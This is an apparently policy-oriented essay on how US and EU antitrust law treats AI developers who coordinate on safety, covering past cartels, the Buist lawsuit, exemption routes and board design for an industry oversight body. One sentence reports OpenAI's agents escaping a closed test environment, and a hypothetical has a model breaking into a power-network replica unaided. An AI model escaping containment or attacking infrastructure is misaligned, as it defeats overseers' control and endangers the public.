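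The companies settled in October 1969 without admitting guilt or paying a fine. They had to end the agreement, license their existing patents to anyone free of charge and stop exchanging confidential technical information about pollution controls. For some years they also couldn't submit joint statements to regulators on emission standards unless the regulator allowed it. This last restriction addressed a risk of capture, since officials who hear one agreed account of what is technically possible can't use one company's claims to challenge another's. A shared oversight body for AI would need a way for members to disagree in front of the government.

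Private suits followed, but antitrust law offered little to some people exposed to the pollution. A federal appeals court held in 1973 that farmers couldn't claim antitrust damages for crops that smog had ruined, because their loss was outside the market in which the car makers had restricted competition.

The European case is more recent, and closer to AI in that the companies were obeying the safety rules. In July 2021 the European Commission found that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had colluded between 2009 and 2014 on how their cars cleaned diesel exhaust. The cars injected a urea solution called AdBlue into the exhaust to break down nitrogen oxides. Using more of it cleans the exhaust better but requires a larger tank or more frequent refills. The companies agreed on tank sizes and on how far a car should go between refills, and they assured one another that nobody would try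 to clean much better than the law required.

The Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission reduced the fines by 20% because it had never before punished a cartel only for restricting technical development. It also told the companies which parts of their cooperation were acceptable, such as standardizing the filler neck of the AdBlue tank and discussing the quality of the fluid.

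Both cases ended in settlements, so neither set a precedent that binds American courts. Still, they show that enforcers will treat an agreement to slow technical progress as a cartel even if nobody fixes a price. They also suggest that members may agree on a minimum safety standard but may not promise each other to go no further.

A joint AI pause would differ from these cartels because the developers would be holding back a source of danger, while the car makers held back protection. That difference matters a great deal to the public, but under *Professional Engineers* it may not help the developers in court. Danger and protection are also hard to separate in AI. A model that can find security flaws could help a criminal break into a bank or help the bank fix those flaws first, and a pause would prevent both uses.

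### How European law differs

The Commission's decision rested on Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit "technical development". Article 101 also covers "concerted practices", which require less coordination than an agreement under American law. In a 2009 case about Dutch mobile phone companies, the EU's highest court held that a single meeting could be enough to establish a concerted practice. If a developer hears a rival's launch date at such a meeting and stays in the market, European authorities can presume that it used the information. An American plaintiff would normally have to prove that the companies had agreed on something, or that the exchange itself harmed competition.

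EU law has a counterpart to the per se rule for agreements whose object is to restrict competition. Authorities don't have to prove that these agreements had any effect, though the companies may still try to qualify for an exemption under Article 101(3).

European courts have also been more open than American ones, which rejected the engineers' society's argument, to justifications unrelated to competition. In *Wouters* (2002), the EU's highest court upheld a Dutch bar rule against partnerships between lawyers and accountants, because the bar could reasonably consider it necessary for the proper practice of law. But the court made clear in its 2023 *European Superleague* judgment that this reasoning doesn't extend to agreements whose object is to restrict competition. It might therefore protect a common testing rule, but probably not an agreement simply to pause development.

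The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. Private plaintiffs in Europe can recover their losses but not triple damages. Article 101 can apply to American developers too, even for a deal made in California, if the deal affects the models on sale in Europe.

### AI conduct ranked by legal exposure

Felstead's analysis of US law supports a rough ranking, by antitrust risk, of what AI developers might do together. The table also draws on more recent enforcement, and the details of a real arrangement could change its rank.

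| Conduct | Legal exposure | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| One developer delays its own model | Very low | There is no agreement |
| Several developers pause separately under public pressure | Low | Acting alike is lawful if nobody has promised anything |
| Developers test each other's released models or share reports of incidents | Low | Clear benefits, and little commercial information changes hands |
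| Developers adopt common test methods or safety standards | Low to moderate | Buyers can compare models, but competition to do better may weaken |
| Developers work together on unreleased models | Moderate | They may learn each other's plans and release dates |
| Developers hire the same auditor, who can trigger a pause for all of them | High | One company's failed test limits its rivals' output |
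| Developers sign a binding agreement to pause | Very high | A court may apply the per se rule to it as a limit on output |
| Developers agree on prices or divide up customers to pay for safety | Near-certain violation | The per se rule plainly applies |

Obeying a law that requires a pause isn't on the list, because it doesn't involve an agreement between competitors.

Developers have mostly kept to the kinds of agreement near the top of the table. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, but only on models already available to the public. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests they may have left out unreleased models for fear of regulators. Testing a rival's unreleased model is more useful because the rival can still fix problems before release, but it also reveals more about the rival's plans.

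Common standards now carry more antitrust risk than they once appeared to. In April 2026 the FTC and several states accused the advertising agencies WPP, Publicis and Dentsu of colluding with their main competitors on a "Brand Safety Floor", a common standard for which websites shouldn't carry advertisements. Columbia Gorge News quotes the FTC as arguing that the agencies would otherwise have competed to develop cheaper and better brand-safety tools. The FTC later finalized settlements with these agencies and with Omnicom and its subsidiary IPG, and proposed a similar one for a sixth agency, Havas.

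If five AI developers adopt the same test for bioweapons, a critic can make much the same argument, that they have stopped competing to build a better test. The FTC didn't have to prove its theory at trial, and it was particularly concerned that the standard cut off revenue from disfavored political views. A test for bioweapons has a stronger justification. But the cases show that even a standard presented as a minimum can attract a lawsuit, and that enforcers' politics may influence which standards they challenge.

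A promise in OpenAI's charter would rank much lower in the table. The company promises to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but it could hardly assist a rival without the rival's consent, and Felstead points out that the two companies might then have an illegal agreement to restrict output. The charter is so vague about when the promise applies that such an agreement may never arise.

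Felstead compares four versions of a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which other developers pause similar work when one developer's tests show dangerous results. Purely voluntary pauses and pauses required by law are safe under antitrust law. A contract between developers carries the most legal risk. Separate contracts with a common auditor are easier to defend because an independent person applies fixed criteria, but each developer still promises to stop when a rival's model fails.

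A pause works better if the developers make firm commitments, notify each other, check that everyone has stopped and punish those who haven't. But each of these steps would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed and what its terms were.

### *Buist v. Anthropic*

The lawsuit over the chief executives' statements of September 12, 2026 may test how little it takes to prove an agreement. Four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in Northern California. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes the plaintiffs as AI users in Florida and California. They want to represent paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini nationwide, and are asking for a jury trial, treble damages and a court order against the alleged agreement.

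The plaintiffs have no leaked emails, confidential witnesses or minutes of meetings. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that they rely on press coverage and named executives' public statements. They describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". In their account, Amodei's essay was the offer and the other executives' replies were the acceptance.

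The plaintiffs cite public statements about antitrust law as proof that the companies knew the risk and went ahead. Amodei had written in an essay that the government would need to issue a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or legislation. Stan reports that OpenAI's head of policy, Chris Lehane, confirmed the next day that joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun several weeks earlier. The plaintiffs' reading of Amodei's request is harsh, since careful people also ask for permission to do things that turn out to be legal. Lehane's statement helps the plaintiffs more because it points to actual contacts between rivals.

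The plaintiffs argue that subscribers pay for products that improve quickly because the companies compete, so an agreement to improve them more slowly makes each subscription worth less. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption. They also don't claim that the safety worries are fake, and under *Professional Engineers* they don't need to.

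The alleged agreement could be challenged in court, because a judge might conclude that the four rivals had agreed only on an opinion. Companies may lawfully ask the government for regulation together, and much of what the executives said did that. Nobody publicly promised to slow down by a certain amount or from a certain date. Altman's remark about not waiting referred to "the work of providing this confidence", which could mean only letting outsiders inspect OpenAI.

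The proof of harm looks even weaker. On the day of the lawsuit, the alleged agreement was less than a week old, and subscribers were using the same models as before. To win damages, the subscribers will have to show that an agreement delayed some improvement and put a value on the delay. OpenAI paused training later that month, but Fortune reported that OpenAI's agents had again escaped a closed test environment, which gave the company a good reason to pause on its own. The subscribers have a better chance of winning a court order, which requires only a threat of harm, but they would still have to prove an agreement existed.

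In early December 2026, the case was less than three months old and had no reported ruling on whether it could proceed. The companies can first try to end it with a motion to dismiss. In deciding that motion, the judge assumes that the facts the plaintiffs allege are true and asks whether they plausibly describe a violation. If the judge denies the motion, the plaintiffs can demand internal documents, including records of those several weeks of contact.

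### A safety group that closed in two days

The Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM) shows how much damage a lawsuit can do before a judge rules on it. Members of the World Federation of Advertisers (WFA) founded GARM in 2019 to help companies keep their advertisements away from harmful content, according to Engadget's *X and an advertising trade group settle a legal dispute* (2026). In August 2024 Elon Musk's social media company X sued the WFA and several advertisers, claiming they had used GARM to organize a boycott that cost X billions of dollars. X had rejoined GARM only a month earlier, according to MediaPost's *WFA, X Settle GARM Suit*.

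Two days after X sued, the WFA announced that GARM would stop its activities. Webster (2024) reported that GARM couldn't afford to fight the case. Techdirt's *Turns Out That Advertisers Not Wanting To Fund Neo-Nazi-Adjacent Content*, a commentary strongly hostile to Musk, also blames a congressional investigation led by Representative Jim Jordan.

Judge Jane Boyle dismissed X's lawsuit in March 2026 and didn't allow X to file it again, according to *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Musk's X Corp accusing advertisers of illegal boycott* (Scarcella, 2026). Boyle held that X hadn't suffered the kind of injury that antitrust law exists to prevent. Customers had taken their money elsewhere, but X hadn't alleged that they did so on behalf of one of its competitors.

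By then GARM had been closed for 19 months, and it did not reopen after the victory. X appealed, and in July 2026 the WFA (2026) settled. It promised not to restart GARM or form "a similar initiative", which X had not been able to win in court.

The case against the advertisers continued on appeal. MediaPost's *DOJ Backs Musk Push To Revive Case Against Advertisers* (2026) reported in August that the Justice Department had sided with X against ten of them. The law professor John Yun (2026) argued in *Brief for Amicus Curiae, Professor John Yun in Support of Appellant* that Boyle had defined antitrust injury too narrowly. In Yun's view, buyers who jointly press a supplier for better terms harm that supplier directly, whether or not its competitors are involved. Law360's *Brands Urge 5th Circ. Not To Revive X's Ad Boycott Suit* reported that the advertisers were still asking the appeals court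 to uphold the dismissal in early November.

Boyle's ruling would give AI developers only limited help in *Buist*. X was a supplier that had lost customers, whereas the chatbot subscribers are customers who say they are getting a worse product, and antitrust law is mainly meant to prevent harm to customers. The subscribers' difficulty is showing that the harm has happened.

An antitrust lawsuit would threaten a shared oversight body more than its biggest members. Anthropic and Google can pay for years of litigation, but a new nonprofit with a small staff may have to close before it can win, and smaller developers may leave at the first threat of a lawsuit. A founder would need to set aside money for a legal defense, and getting legal protection before the members start to cooperate would be better still.

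## How cooperation on safety can be made lawful

In September 2026 Dario Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let rival developers hold certain conversations about safety. He wrote that some ways of coordinating the pace of AI were "legally challenging" and would need government support. According to Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, Amodei asked governments only to permit the talks, not to join them. The plaintiffs in *Buist*, as summarized by Stan, argued that the companies had neither a waiver nor an exemption from Congress and weren't acting on any agency's orders.

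No American official can waive antitrust law for a company. The Justice Department and the FTC can promise not to sue, but customers and state attorneys general can still sue, and only a statute can exempt the company from liability.

To compare the possible routes, suppose one of five leading developers tests an unreleased model, and the model breaks into a replica of a power company's network without human help. The other four are close to having similar models. All five agree to hold back any model with that ability for 60 days while they build safeguards. This is an agreement between competitors to limit output, and without legal protection, a court might apply the per se rule to it.

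### Letters from the antitrust agencies

A company that is unsure whether a plan is legal can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter. Before carrying out the plan, the company describes it in writing and supplies the relevant documents. The Department replies that it does or doesn't currently intend to challenge the plan, or declines to answer, and it normally publishes both the request and the reply. It has never brought criminal charges over a plan that it had cleared after full disclosure. But it can still bring a civil case later, and its letter doesn't bind anyone else.

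The FTC's advisory opinions work in much the same way. The agency's staff issue most of them, and the commissioners are free to disagree. An opinion from the commissioners themselves protects a company more, because they must withdraw it before they act against a company that relied on it in good faith.

Both procedures often take months, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, an article by people who advised the sponsors of an AI antitrust bill. The five developers' 60 days could run out before they got a reply.

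The agencies can move faster if they want to. On March 24, 2020, early in the coronavirus pandemic, they promised to answer urgent health-related requests within seven days of receiving the necessary information. By April 4 the Justice Department had cleared a plan by five medical distributors, including McKesson and Cardinal Health, to work with federal officials on finding masks and gowns and sending them where they were needed most. But those companies were trying to increase supply, while the AI developers would be asking the Department to approve a restriction of it. Even a favorable letter couldn't change the Supreme Court's holding in *Professional Engineers*.

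General guidelines are an easier way to reassure companies, but the agencies currently have none on collaboration between competitors. They withdrew the previous ones in December 2024, after 24 years. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, voted against withdrawing them without a replacement. The old guidelines had a "safety zone" for companies that together held no more than 20% of a market, which would probably have excluded a group of leading AI developers. The zone also never covered per se violations. The withdrawal therefore removed little protection for these developers, though they did lose a useful account of how the agencies reason.

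In February 2026 the two agencies opened a public inquiry into new guidelines. RAND, the Competitive Enterprise Institute and others asked them to address AI safety. After the AI antitrust bill was introduced in July, Just Security noted that the agencies still hadn't issued any guidance on AI security, and antitrust experts were still asking for it in November. Felstead would like new guidelines to describe when a pause might fall under the rule of reason. That could reassure developers' lawyers about a lawsuit from the federal government, but a judge hearing a private lawsuit could ignore the guidelines.

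### Registering joint research

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act partially protects companies that notify the government of their joint research. Companies have 90 days after signing a written agreement to tell the Justice Department and the FTC who the members are and what they plan to do. Neither agency has to approve the project. A short notice then appears in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

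Anyone can still sue, but a successful plaintiff recovers only its actual losses. In the earlier example of 20 million chatbot subscribers, this would reduce the damages from $1.44 billion to $480 million. Courts must also judge the research under the rule of reason, even in cases under state antitrust law.

The Act would suit a joint project to design better cyberattack tests. It wouldn't cover the 60-day pause, because it excludes most agreements that restrict what the members sell outside the project. The five developers could register their test and still face treble damages for how they acted on its results. Just Security adds that researchers often need to cooperate before anyone has time to draft a contract.

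The Act treats standards organizations differently. A body that registers its work on standards gets the protection, but the companies that take part do not.

### Agreements with the government in the room

The strongest protection in current law comes from the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute. As the Mercatus Center points out, Title VII of the act lets companies make voluntary agreements that would normally violate antitrust law.

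A federal department must first find a threat to national defense, a term that in this Act includes the protection of critical infrastructure. It then works out an agreement with the companies. The attorney general, after consulting the chair of the FTC, must find that no less anticompetitive arrangement could reasonably achieve the same purpose. A company that follows the agreement has a defense against civil and criminal antitrust cases under federal and state law. The company must prove that it acted within the agreement, and it loses the defense if the plaintiff shows that it acted in order to violate antitrust law.

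The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used this procedure during the pandemic. It held a public meeting in May 2020, and an agreement on making and distributing medical supplies took effect on August 17. The agreement came quickly for such a formal process but too late for the shortages of that spring, when the distributors had to rely on their review letter. The five AI developers would have the same problem if they began the procedure only after the failed test.

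Rival AI developers and governments could prepare a safety agreement in advance, as the oil industry did. After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, industrial countries founded the International Energy Agency and agreed to share oil in a severe shortage. Governments needed the oil companies' help, because the companies knew which cargoes they could redirect. But rivals who exchange supply data and decide who will deliver where look like a cartel. So in 1975 Congress gave companies that took part an antitrust defense for actions covered by an approved plan. In return, the companies have to keep records of their meetings, which the Justice Department and the FTC can monitor. The two agencies also report to Congress every six months on how the arrangement affects competition.

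An agreement among AI developers could include a plan that specifies which test result triggers a pause, how long the pause lasts and who can end it early. The attorney general would examine the plan in advance, so the department in charge would only need to activate it. The arrangement is open to political abuse, because a president could leave a disliked developer out of the agreement or refuse to activate the plan until a favored company had released its model.

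A shared body doesn't get this protection just by inviting officials to its meetings. In the 1930s, oil companies bought up surplus gasoline to support its price, and later argued that federal officials knew about the purchases and approved of them. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940) that this was no defense, because the companies hadn't obtained approval in the way the statute required. Developers who rely on informal encouragement from the White House would be taking a similar risk.

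### The Schiff-Banks bill

The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would let developers act without waiting for a department to sponsor them. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced it on July 23, 2026, and members of both parties are backing it in the House.

The new bill is modeled on a cybersecurity law. In April 2014 the antitrust agencies announced that companies could legitimately share information about cyber threats, but many companies remained nervous. Congress passed an antitrust exemption 20 months later. The new bill would similarly protect companies that share information and assistance on AI risks. It would also protect agreements to delay or limit AI, which are quite different from sharing information.

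Senator Adam Schiff's office (2026), in *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, emphasizes the threat of Chinese companies copying American models. It describes the second clause as covering limits on the deployment of "high-risk AI models". The bill itself is broader. It would allow companies to limit the release, use, development, training, testing or evaluation of any AI, as long as they do so to reduce one of six risks:

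- theft, copying or weaponization of AI by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or by an entity they control, in a way that seriously threatens national security
- substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or loss of control over it
- a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee, contain or shut down an AI system
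- AI that improves AI by itself and thereby creates a substantial risk of any of the above
- vulnerability to unauthorized access that creates such a risk or benefits one of the four countries

The 60-day pause fits the second item easily. Job losses and harm to children aren't on the list, so developers couldn't use the exemption for joint rules on those subjects.

Companies must act for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing a covered risk, though the definition lets an "insubstantial part" of the action serve other purposes. Suppose one of the five developers couldn't have launched for two months anyway because of a bug in its model. It would gain a lot from making its rivals wait. A court would have to decide whether that gain was one of its purposes or only a welcome side effect, and would probably look at executives' emails to find out.

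The test concerns why the companies paused, not whether they needed to pause for so long. The bill sets no maximum length and does not require the least restrictive solution, so a 600-day pause could qualify, although a judge would find its stated purpose harder to believe.

Before a joint delay begins, the companies must send the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division a written notice of the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. They don't need approval, and there is no waiting period, so the five developers could start the pause as soon as they send the notice, which is useful in an emergency. But antitrust lawyers can't easily judge whether a failed cyberattack test justifies a 60-day delay, and the bill doesn't require them to ask CAISI or any other technical agency.

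The public also couldn't obtain the notice under the Freedom of Information Act, and the Department could use it only in connection with the bill's provisions on injunctions. Secrecy makes sense while a model's dangerous skill could help hackers, but the bill sets no end date for it. Customers and start-ups might never learn that five delays came from one agreement. The research act discussed above gives companies much less protection and still makes them disclose their project to the public.

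If somebody did sue, the companies would have to prove it more likely than not that they had acted in good faith and solely for the purpose the exemption covers. Putting the burden on them is reasonable, since they know their own motives. But a judge usually can't settle a question about motives until the plaintiff has seen internal documents, so the companies could still face a long and expensive case. The exemption would improve their chance of winning more than it would reduce the cost of being sued, and a small oversight body might not survive that cost. The defense would also apply in state antitrust cases, because the bill borrows a definition of antitrust law that includes state laws consistent with the federal ones.

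The attorney general could ask a court to stop a joint delay. If the companies failed to prove their purpose, ordinary antitrust law would apply. If they succeeded, the attorney general would have to show that the delay was likely to increase the covered risks overall, for example because power companies couldn't use the new models to find their own security flaws. Showing that customers would pay higher prices wouldn't be enough.

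The bill's ban on ordinary cartel behavior also has a gap. The exemption would not permit price-fixing, dividing up a market, monopolizing, boycotts or exchanges of price information, but this limit applies only to the clause on sharing information, not to the clause on joint delays. A simple price agreement would remain illegal, because fixing a price isn't a way of delaying or limiting AI, but other deals are less clear. For example, the five developers might agree to release their models only to trusted customers for 60 days, with one developer serving banks and another serving hospitals, and call this a limit on deployment. If a customer accused them of dividing up the market, they could reply that Congress had ruled that out only for information sharing. They might still lose because of their purpose, but Congress should close the gap so that they can't make this argument.

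The omission may be deliberate. A joint delay resembles a boycott or a division of the market, so a flat ban on boycotts and market division could cancel the exemption. Congress could apply the ban on price-fixing and exchanges of price information to both clauses, and allow other restrictions only where the notified delay can't work without them.

Google was the only frontier developer among the endorsers that Schiff's office listed. Congress can also pass an antitrust exemption as part of a larger bill. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported in September that senators had earlier secured a narrow exemption in the annual defense policy bill, which Congress treats as must-pass legislation.

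### Orders from a regulator or a supervised body

The five developers would hardly need an exemption if the law required them to stop after a failed test. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution but thinks it is unlikely to happen soon. Several proposals in Congress would let a regulator block dangerous models, and the regulator's order would protect the companies in the same way.

A new statute could also give this power to a self-regulatory organization. Its protection from antitrust suits would then depend largely on whether its supervisor could review its decisions. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had made its members cut their direct phone lines to a Texas broker and refused to tell the broker why. The Supreme Court allowed an antitrust suit because the SEC had no power to review that decision. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Court rejected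 an antitrust challenge to the exchange's fixed commissions because the SEC did have power over them. An AI body that ordered a 60-day pause would be much safer from antitrust suits if its supervisor could reverse the order.

A state that created such a body would have to supervise it actively. North Carolina's dental board, which consisted mostly of practicing dentists, told cheaper competitors who weren't dentists to stop whitening teeth. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the board had no antitrust immunity, because no state official had reviewed what it did.

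### The European route

Article 101(3) of the EU treaty allows an agreement that restricts competition if it meets four conditions. The agreement must improve production or distribution or promote technical or economic progress. Consumers must receive a fair share of the benefit. The restriction must be indispensable, and the agreement must not allow the companies to eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market.

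Companies used to notify the European Commission of their agreements and wait for an exemption. The EU abolished that system in 2004, so companies now assess their own agreements and have to prove that an agreement meets the four conditions if someone challenges it. The Commission can still declare on its own initiative that Article 101 doesn't apply to an agreement, but it has never done so, which makes Constantin's conclusion that Europe has no waiver to grant nearly right. The Commission can also send informal letters, as it did in April 2020 to an association of generic drug makers that wanted to coordinate production of scarce hospital medicines. As with the American distributors, the aim was to increase supply.

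The Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors would help with a common cyberattack test. A standard is usually acceptable if any competitor can help write it, the process is transparent, nobody has to adopt it, and everyone can use it on fair terms. A more generous "soft safe harbour" covers sustainability standards. It lets members commit to a minimum as long as each remains free to do better, which the diesel cartel had prevented. It also requires either that the standard not significantly raise prices or reduce quality, or that the members together hold no more than 20% of the market. The guidelines define sustainability broadly, but it is uncertain whether protection from AI-assisted cyberattacks would count.

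The pause itself would have to meet all four conditions. The developers could argue that it benefits their customers, who also depend on the electricity grid. This argument has a better chance than a safety argument in an American court, because Article 101(3) doesn't limit the benefits to competition. Indispensability would be harder to prove, because the developers would need evidence that each couldn't have just delayed its own model and that 30 days would have been too short. An American exemption wouldn't protect them under EU law, so a pause that affected European customers would have to satisfy both legal systems.

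| Route | What the five developers file, and who decides | When a protected pause could start | Who could still sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department letter | A request; the Department states its intentions | Usually after months | Anyone; a federal suit is unlikely |
| FTC advisory opinion | A request; the commissioners or their staff answer | Usually after months | Anyone; an FTC suit is unlikely |
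| Research act | A notice within 90 days of signing; nobody approves it | Never, because the Act covers the test but not the pause | Anyone, for treble damages over the pause |
| Defense Production Act | An agreement; a department sponsors it and the attorney general reviews it | After months, or within days if the plan already exists | Anyone, but companies that followed the agreement have a defense |
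| Schiff-Banks bill (not law) | A secret notice; nobody approves it | As soon as they send the notice | Anyone, but companies that prove their purpose have a defense |
| Regulator's order (needs a new law) | Nothing; the regulator decides | When the order takes effect | A suit over obeying the order should fail |
| EU Article 101(3) | Nothing; the companies assess themselves | At once, at their own risk | The Commission, national authorities and customers |

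### Exemption, guidance or neither

Supporters of an exemption argue that fear of antitrust law is already preventing useful work. In off-the-record discussions, employees of leading developers often blame their own lawyers' caution, according to Just Security. Competition and personal rivalries may also keep the companies apart, according to the same article. A company that doesn't want to cooperate can easily use legal fear as an excuse, so it is hard to tell how much an exemption would change. In Lawfare in March, Felstead suggested either amending existing laws or copying the cybersecurity exemption, but he opposes a general exemption for AI companies.

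Most of the antitrust specialists whom the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an antitrust exemption for a joint slowdown but welcomed guidance or prompt review letters. One warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another preferred guidance because agencies can change it more easily than Congress can change a statute. Evan Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, thinks existing law gives the companies more room to cooperate than the debate suggests (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

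The case for guidance is convincing for shared tests and incident reports, because these carry little antitrust risk and the companies mostly need reassurance. Guidance isn't enough for a 60-day pause, because it wouldn't stop a customer from suing for treble damages. Anyone who opposes an exemption for the pause should therefore either accept that it may not happen or support a regulator who can order one. One of the Chamber's contributors took the second position and called for regulation in advance.

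Other critics see the request as a pretext. Hendrix (2026) reports in *'Pace the Frontier,' They Say. But Who Sets the Pace?* that David Sacks told the developers to stop pretending they needed antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel". Sacks argued that each company could slow down on its own, and that the risk of being sued over a damaging cyberattack already gave it a selfish reason to do so. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

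Those two requests don't contradict each other, since a company might want to cooperate while Congress is still writing the rules. Sacks is right that a developer can delay its own model, but this doesn't help much if four rivals release similar ones the next week. The critics have a stronger argument when they object to the size of the request. Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver for certain conversations. By October, AI companies were seeking a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration meant that the companies want to keep competitors out.

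Congress can't verify the companies' motives, but it can write an exemption that would be of little use to a cartel. The oil precedent is a better model than the Schiff-Banks bill because it has officials examine the plan before the companies rely on it. For emergencies, a law could let a pause begin at once and end after ten days unless the government, with technical advice from CAISI, approves more time. The companies would have to keep records of their meetings, and the government would publish the notice once the danger had passed. The five developers could still get their 60 days under those rules if they persuaded the government that they needed the time.

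## Who gets a seat and how votes are counted

Once the law allows a shared body to operate, its founder has to decide which companies must join, which may vote, and how many votes it takes to pass a rule. Thomas has worked out these details more fully than Google or Hassabis. The history of FINRA and standards bodies is a useful check on the resulting design, because companies have found ways around similar rules.

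### Who has to join

The membership threshold decides which companies have to obey the rules and which ones elect the industry's governors. Suppose five developers have models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and seven smaller developers have models between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. Only the first five can vote if the threshold is 10²⁶, but lowering it to 10²⁵ would let the other seven outvote them. The five would therefore have a selfish reason to keep the threshold high, even if the smaller models turned out to be dangerous.

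That is a good reason to let the supervisor set the threshold, as Thomas suggests, but a supervisor could misuse that power too. An administration that disliked the board could lower the threshold shortly before an election to bring in friendlier voters. The law could discourage this by making new members follow the rules immediately but wait a year to vote.

The founder also has to choose what the threshold measures. A count of training operations is easy to apply because a developer knows roughly how many it will use before training starts. But as training methods improve, a later model may reach the same abilities with fewer operations and fall below the threshold. Anthropic's June proposal instead combined several financial triggers, which are easy to audit but could miss a new company with a powerful model and hardly any revenue. The capability threshold that Google and Thomas want to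 adopt later would require somebody to test a model before anyone knows whether its maker is a member, and a developer that would rather not join has little reason to test thoroughly.

A workable compromise is to start with a threshold of training operations and let the supervisor add companies that it misses. Thomas would allow such additions for newcomers "plainly structured to evade the rules". For example, one company might train a model to just below the threshold and sell it to a sister company that finishes the training. The supervisor should have to publish its reasons for adding a company, since it could otherwise use this power to harass companies.

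### Who may vote

Some companies would have to follow the rules without a say in them. Thomas would give foreign developers no seats or votes, partly because their staff couldn't get the security clearances needed for sensitive tests. Companies that deploy open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, would answer to the supervisor and stay outside the SRO.

Denying a vote makes sense for a hospital that runs a downloaded model, because it didn't train the model and knows little about how to test it. But if an American developer that trains and publishes a frontier model has no vote, all the industry governors will come from companies that sell access to their models and would like fewer free competitors. They could propose, for example, that every developer must be able to switch off a dangerous model within an hour. Nobody can switch off copies on other people's computers, so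 this rule would amount to a ban on publishing frontier models.

The governors who propose such a ban would gain customers from it, so they shouldn't have the final word, even if the ban is justified and they are sincere. An open-weight developer above the threshold should be an ordinary voting member, and the supervisor should decide for itself on any rule that open-weight models can't possibly meet. Hassabis would go further and reserve board seats for representatives of open-source AI.

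Start-ups are easier to accommodate. Thomas wants the threshold to include those that build new frontier models. A start-up a year away from the threshold would have no vote on the tests it will later face. It should at least be able to read draft rules and comment on them before the board votes.

Some members also own shares in others, which is a harder problem. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, and Google owned about 14% of Anthropic, without voting rights, according to court filings that year. Google profits when Anthropic does well, so it might favor a rule that suited both companies and hurt Meta. Thomas relies on the independent governors to outvote such blocs.

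A founder could also give linked companies a single shared vote. Anthropic would reasonably object that Google competes with it and doesn't control it. A milder rule would let both companies vote but allow only one to hold a board seat at a time.

### A seat for each developer or elections

In April, Thomas proposed a board seat for every member company. By July, Thomas had replaced this with a smaller number of governors whom the members elect together, partly to limit the board's size. If independent governors must outnumber industry governors by two, a board that seats a dozen developers needs 26 people, while a board with five elected industry governors needs twelve.

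The other reason was that a governor who needs votes from several companies has a harder time pushing a rule that helps only one. Thomas accepts that the founding developers may insist on their own seats for a while. In that case, the law would require elections once membership passed a fixed number.

Whether elections have the intended effect depends on the voting method. Suppose twelve developers elect five governors, and each developer can vote for five candidates. Any seven developers that agree on a list will fill every seat, leaving the other five with no one on the board. If each developer can vote for only one candidate, any three that agree are certain to win a seat. The second method is much better for a body that is supposed to represent rivals.

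FINRA protects smaller companies by reserving board seats for them. Ten of the 23 seats belong to industry, twelve to the public, and one to the chief executive. Brokerage firms elect seven of the ten industry governors: three for firms with up to 150 registered staff, one for mid-size firms, and three for firms with 500 or more. The board appoints the other three industry governors and all the public ones. An AI body could similarly reserve one of its five industry seats for developers below a certain revenue.

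### How to choose independent governors

Thomas proposes a board on which independent governors outnumber industry governors by two or three. A nominating committee with an independent majority would propose candidates to the full board. A candidate would need both a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the sitting independents. The supervisor could veto the board's choice but wouldn't have to approve every one. Governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them.

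Dual approval should keep out a former lobbyist whom the developers like but the independents don't, as well as someone who knows so little about AI that the companies would ignore them. Thomas doesn't think governors have to be famous scientists, because staff would draft the rules and run the tests. Governors would need judgment and the willingness to challenge powerful companies, much like an activist investor. This is plausible for most decisions, but at least a few of the independents should be able to tell when a technical argument is wrong, so that they don't have to take the industry governors' word for it.

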